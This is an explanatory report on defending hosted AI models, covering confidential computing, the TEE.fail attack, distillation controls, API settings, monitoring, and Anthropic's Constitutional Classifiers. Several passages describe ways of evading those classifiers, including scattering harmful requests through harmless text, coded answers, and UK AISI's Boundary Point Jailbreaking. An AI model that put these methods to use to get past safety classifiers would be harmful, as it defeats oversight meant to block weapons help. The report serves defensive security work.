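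Confidential computing can have little effect on speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, while common default configurations lost 30% to 40%. Much of the difference came from how often the main processor sent the GPU an instruction, since each one took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In a simulation, sending 181 instructions separately for each step slowed the model by a factor of 2.41, but recording them all and sending them as one reduced that factor to 1.04. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

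Physical attacks have since shown where it fails. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack works because the same data written to the same memory location always produces the same encrypted output. By matching repeated patterns, they recovered the secret key used to authenticate an Intel server's attestations. They could then forge attestations, and they ran GPU work without protection while passing NVIDIA's check with an attestation from a different computer.

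The attacker needs both physical access and control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Intel treats physical attacks of this kind as out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD announced no plans for a fix for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't correct the encryption on current chips with an update. They suggest that customers check that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept attestations only from chips known to be in one.

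Confidential computing is therefore a good defense when the threat profile lists a remote intruder or an administrator who works through software. The host company controls the building, so confidential computing protects poorly against it, and a developer that doesn't trust the host at all shouldn't give it the weights.

### API settings

Large-scale distillation requires fraudulent accounts, and identity checks make each one more expensive. If a convincing false identity cost $20, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February complaint would have cost $480,000. Checks also turn away some students and small companies that can't produce the right documents, so the provider might require checks only for Alder, or only for accounts that want high usage limits. Identity checks don't help against stolen keys, which are already tied to a real customer's identity.

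Because distillers spread their requests thinly across many accounts, the provider needs a second quota on the combined requests of accounts that appear to belong together. Honest groups could exceed it too, so the provider should respond to the first breach by asking about the usage rather than banning the accounts. When customers come through a reseller, the provider may see only the reseller's account. The contract can require the reseller to tag each customer's requests with a consistent identifier.

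The provider also has to decide what each response contains. Most of the optional fields are useful to somebody.

| Field | What it helps an attacker do | Who loses if the provider removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Precise confidence score | Infer membership, search for evasive inputs, copy a small model | Users who rank or check cases by score |
| Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Train a closer copy | Customers who measure the model's uncertainty |
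| Probabilities of text the customer supplies | Find private records in fine-tuning data | Researchers who evaluate models |
| Full reasoning | Distil the model | Customers who check how it reached an answer |
| Number of cached tokens | Detect another customer's prompt in a shared cache | Customers who check their bills |
| Detailed error messages | Attack the serving software | Engineers who are fixing a faulty request |

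If each customer has a separate cache, reporting the number of cached tokens is harmless, so the provider can keep that field. It can send customers a short error code and keep the details in its own log. The other fields could be off by default and available on request. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to look for secure defaults in APIs because developers often accept the defaults.

The provider should decide separately whether to offer fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy warns that tests of a model's safeguards may be difficult or impossible to pass if untrusted users can fine-tune it without moderation. For a model like Alder, the provider should either not offer fine-tuning or limit it to vetted customers and screen their training examples. Refusing to offer it for Birch would only inconvenience honest customers, because Birch's weights are public and attackers can fine-tune them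 elsewhere.

Vetting can also reduce the burden of other controls. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain filters after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules. An exempt vaccine laboratory can ask questions that the filter would otherwise block, but Anthropic still monitors the laboratory's use and can turn the filter back on.

### Watching for abuse without reading everything

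Detecting many of these attacks requires inspecting requests, but customers often choose a cloud platform because it promises not to read their data. Control LOG-15 of the AI Controls Matrix requires companies to log the content and metadata of all inputs to AI models, but one of the checks for cloud providers is that the logs don't capture sensitive customer data unless the service explicitly needs it and the customer agreement protects it. Almost every prompt to the insurer's assistant contains sensitive data. The matrix gives even less help with outputs, because the Cloud Security Alliance's checks under LOG-16, "Output Monitoring", are about synchronising clocks and seem to belong to another control.

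Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has changed its policy on access to customers' prompts and outputs more than once this year. Its Bedrock service runs other developers' models in accounts that AWS operates and the developers can't enter. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described detection as fully automated, with no human review of prompts or outputs. In June, customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Bedrock send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. Data for every earlier model had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). The security analysts at Securosis objected that, without that boundary, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

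AWS now marks the sharing mode as "legacy". In a newer mode, AWS's own staff can review the data, but the developer can't see it. Some developers make this review a condition of access to their models. By August, AWS was also describing a programme that exempts eligible customers from data retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days for automated detection, and it plans to let customers hold the encryption keys and supply the storage. Customers need to check the setting for each model, because an option that stops them from retrieving stored responses doesn't necessarily stop AWS from keeping the data for safety review.

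Microsoft similarly lets its staff analyse prompts and outputs for harmful content and patterns of misuse. Reviewers may receive a sample of flagged material from a store in the customer's own region, according to Microsoft Tech Community. Large customers that Microsoft manages directly can apply for an exemption, and if it is approved, Microsoft stores none of their prompts or outputs. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

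Both companies therefore currently have the host do the reading by default, rather than the developer. This is easier for customers to accept because they already have a contract with the host. But the host is less likely than the developer to recognise an attack that has already appeared on other platforms.

The provider can use the threat profile to settle much of this conflict one model at a time. Jailbreaks and distillation score highly for Alder, so the provider has a reason to keep flagged exchanges for a limited time and let a few people read them. Nobody can jailbreak Cedar into writing dangerous text, and a log of patients' scans would be one more thing to steal, so the provider can record who sent a request and when, without keeping the scan.

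### Adversarial training

Some controls change the model itself. For a classifier, the usual method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs. Using the same symbols as for evasion, the developer looks for the weights w that

minimise the average over training examples of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ e of L(f(x + d), y) ]

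The part in square brackets is the attacker's search for the most damaging small change d. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed input. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. This training protects mainly against changes of the type and size it used, and it often makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

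A copy of MITRE's ATLAS data from 2024, kept by the Luxembourg incident response centre CIRCL, lists adversarial training as an example of "Model Hardening". But the method may be the wrong choice for Cedar, because only one hospital can send it scans and its threat profile gives evasion the lowest likelihood score. Any loss of accuracy from the training would affect every patient, while the protection would matter only in an attack that the provider thinks unlikely.

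Developers can also train language models on examples of jailbreaks and injections, but in the study of 12 defences, adaptive attacks beat every defence of this kind. Developers of the most capable models therefore add separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs.

### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the best-known system of this kind. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. Anthropic then trained one classifier on these examples to check prompts and another to check answers. The second reads each answer as the model writes it, so it can stop the model partway through. The system used 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it difficult to deploy.

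*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. They could also have the model answer in coded language that the output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the question. These attacks reduced the model's performance. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

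The new system reads the question and answer together. To keep this affordable, it starts with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer:

probability of harm = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is a list of the model's internal activations, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the total into a probability. On one open-weight model, a probe like this would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

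The table compares four versions. The "2025 design" is Cunningham and colleagues' reconstruction, which refused less traffic than the original. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction.

| Version | Computation, relative to the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities found / attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
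|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, small then large | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in added computation is the clearest result. If the 2025 design adds 23% to a model's computation, the newest version adds less than 1%. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that receives 10 million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them, including some harmless ones, instead of 38,000 at the original rate.

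The improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. Even if the newest version were no better than the 2025 design, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the bounty rules and some of the questions changed between tests. But in 1,700 hours of testing the newest version, nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions, so that version is at least hard for people to beat. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

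A cloud provider can't always copy this design. The probe needs the model's internal activations, which the provider has for Birch but may have no right to use for another developer's closed model. The classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A provider that also wanted to block help with cyberattacks would probably refuse more legitimate requests, since security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers.

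### Do these defences hold, or only slow attackers down?

In more than 3,700 hours of human testing, only one attack on the original Constitutional Classifiers fully succeeded. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes an automated attack that has since beaten them. The only feedback it needs is whether the classifier blocked each request. It uses requests close to the line between allowed and blocked to identify which changes help.

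UK AISI scored the answers to harmful questions by how much specific technical detail they contained. The attack raised the average score against Anthropic's classifiers from 0% to 25.5%, or 68% with some additional prompting, and reached 75.6% against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The runs cost about $330 and $210 respectively. UK AISI thinks that better classifiers alone may not stop the method, because it is a general way of searching for attacks. Together with the failure of the 12 defences, these results are strong evidence that nobody should rely on defences in or around the model.

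The same experiment also suggests that these defences are worth having. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with UK AISI's help. It sent 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system and 800,000 to OpenAI's, from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. If the classifier blocked half of the 660,000 and the provider closed each account after 100 blocked requests, an attacker would need 3,300 accounts. Distillers have run more accounts than that, but an amateur probably couldn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since added measures against this attack.

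Xander Davies of UK AISI says in *State of Jailbreaks* that the subject is hard for outsiders to follow because system cards, academic papers and social media posts suggest different conclusions. These sources disagree partly because they describe different attackers. A state laboratory with months to work and a teenager with one evening may correctly report opposite results for the same model.

The sceptics are right that a provider should never rely on a classifier or a trained refusal alone to prevent serious harm. But a defence that only slows attackers down is much more useful when staff monitor its alerts. In the human competition, attackers needed about 6 attempts for an even chance of success without the MELON defence and about 173 with it. Suppose each suspicious attempt has a 1% chance of leading staff to block the account. The chance of catching the attacker is then about 6% within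 6 attempts and 82% within 173. The provider gets little of this benefit if nobody reads the alerts or if attackers can open new accounts for free.

### Logging, response and repairs

The OWASP AI Exchange advises keeping enough context to reconstruct what happened, particularly for attacks that unfold over many requests. How much is enough depends on the profile. For Alder, investigators would need each tool call and the outside text the model read before it, as well as blocked requests, links between accounts and traffic from the weight store. For Birch, the important records show which customers' jobs ran on which GPU and when, and how many memory errors each card corrected. For Cedar, the provider needs to know which key sent each request, from what network address and how often, because a staff member who tests one patient's record after another may leave no other sign.

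Some of the analysis can happen after the exchange. Anthropic runs slower checks on stored exchanges alongside its live classifiers. These checks are more accurate because no user is waiting for an answer, but they run too late to stop the exchange. They reveal jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed and legitimate requests they wrongly blocked.

When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks, depending on the danger. One method is to train a classifier on many variations of the attack written by a language model. This works best against attacks similar to the original. Anthropic also pays people who report jailbreaks so that it hears about them early. RAND recommends such rewards too, along with a clear way for users to report harmful outputs.

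A cloud company that hosts someone else's closed model can't retrain it, but within minutes it can suspend an account, turn off a tool, stop accepting images until it has patched the server, or return to an earlier version. The developer has to correct the model and any classifiers it supplies, and the corrected model needs the same tests as any other new version. The two companies should therefore agree in their contract who may take a model offline without asking, how quickly each must tell the other about an attack, and who informs customers. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's SEF-01 control, auditors check that a company has defined these roles and practises using them.

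Anthropic requires the companies that host its models to match its own security controls, including approval for access, audit logs, integrity checks and penetration tests. It applies the same live classifiers everywhere, though its slower monitoring works somewhat differently on partners' systems. If an open-weight model has no developer under contract, the host has to do the developer's job as well as its own. The host can add filters or fine-tune its own copy, but it can't repair the copies that other people have downloaded.

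### Settings for the three invented models

The table applies these choices to Alder, Birch and Cedar. The numbers are the scores from their threat profiles.

| Model | Setting | Line of the profile behind it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | The user approves e-mails to new addresses; the browsing tool can't reach internal systems | Indirect prompt injection, 7: the model can act on outside text without approval | Slower e-mail tasks |
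| Alder | Identity checks for high usage; quotas on linked accounts; reasoning stays hidden | Distillation, 7: rivals want the reasoning | Paperwork, and less insight into answers |
| Alder | Classifiers read questions and answers together; the provider keeps flagged exchanges for 30 days | Jailbreak, 6: the safeguards protect abilities that aren't available elsewhere | Some wrong refusals; staff may read flagged prompts |
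| Alder | A total cap of 10 megabits a second on data leaving the weight store; two people approve access | Weight theft, 5: unlikely but very harmful | None for customers; slower work for engineers |
| Birch | Each machine runs only one customer's code at a time | Attack by another tenant, 6: customers share a GPU or host machine | Higher prices |
| Birch | Error correction on for every card | Same entry: testers found it off on a quarter of the cards | Slightly slower cards with less usable memory |
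| Birch | The provider screens training examples and retests each fine-tuned version | Poisoning and backdoors, 5 | A longer wait for new versions |
| Birch | Content filters are optional | Jailbreak, 4: anyone can run a copy without safeguards | Customers have to choose their own filters |
| Cedar | A private endpoint that accepts requests only from the hospital's network | Membership inference, 5: the attacker may have a stolen key | Staff at home must connect through the hospital |
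| Cedar | A label and one of three confidence levels | Same entry: the attacker can see a precise score | Doctors can't rank patients by exact score |
| Cedar | Logs record the key, address and time of each request, but not the scan | Same entry: the attacker may be a member of staff | Harder to investigate a wrong result |
| Cedar | No adversarial training | Evasion, 4: only one hospital can send scans | None, and accuracy stays as it was |
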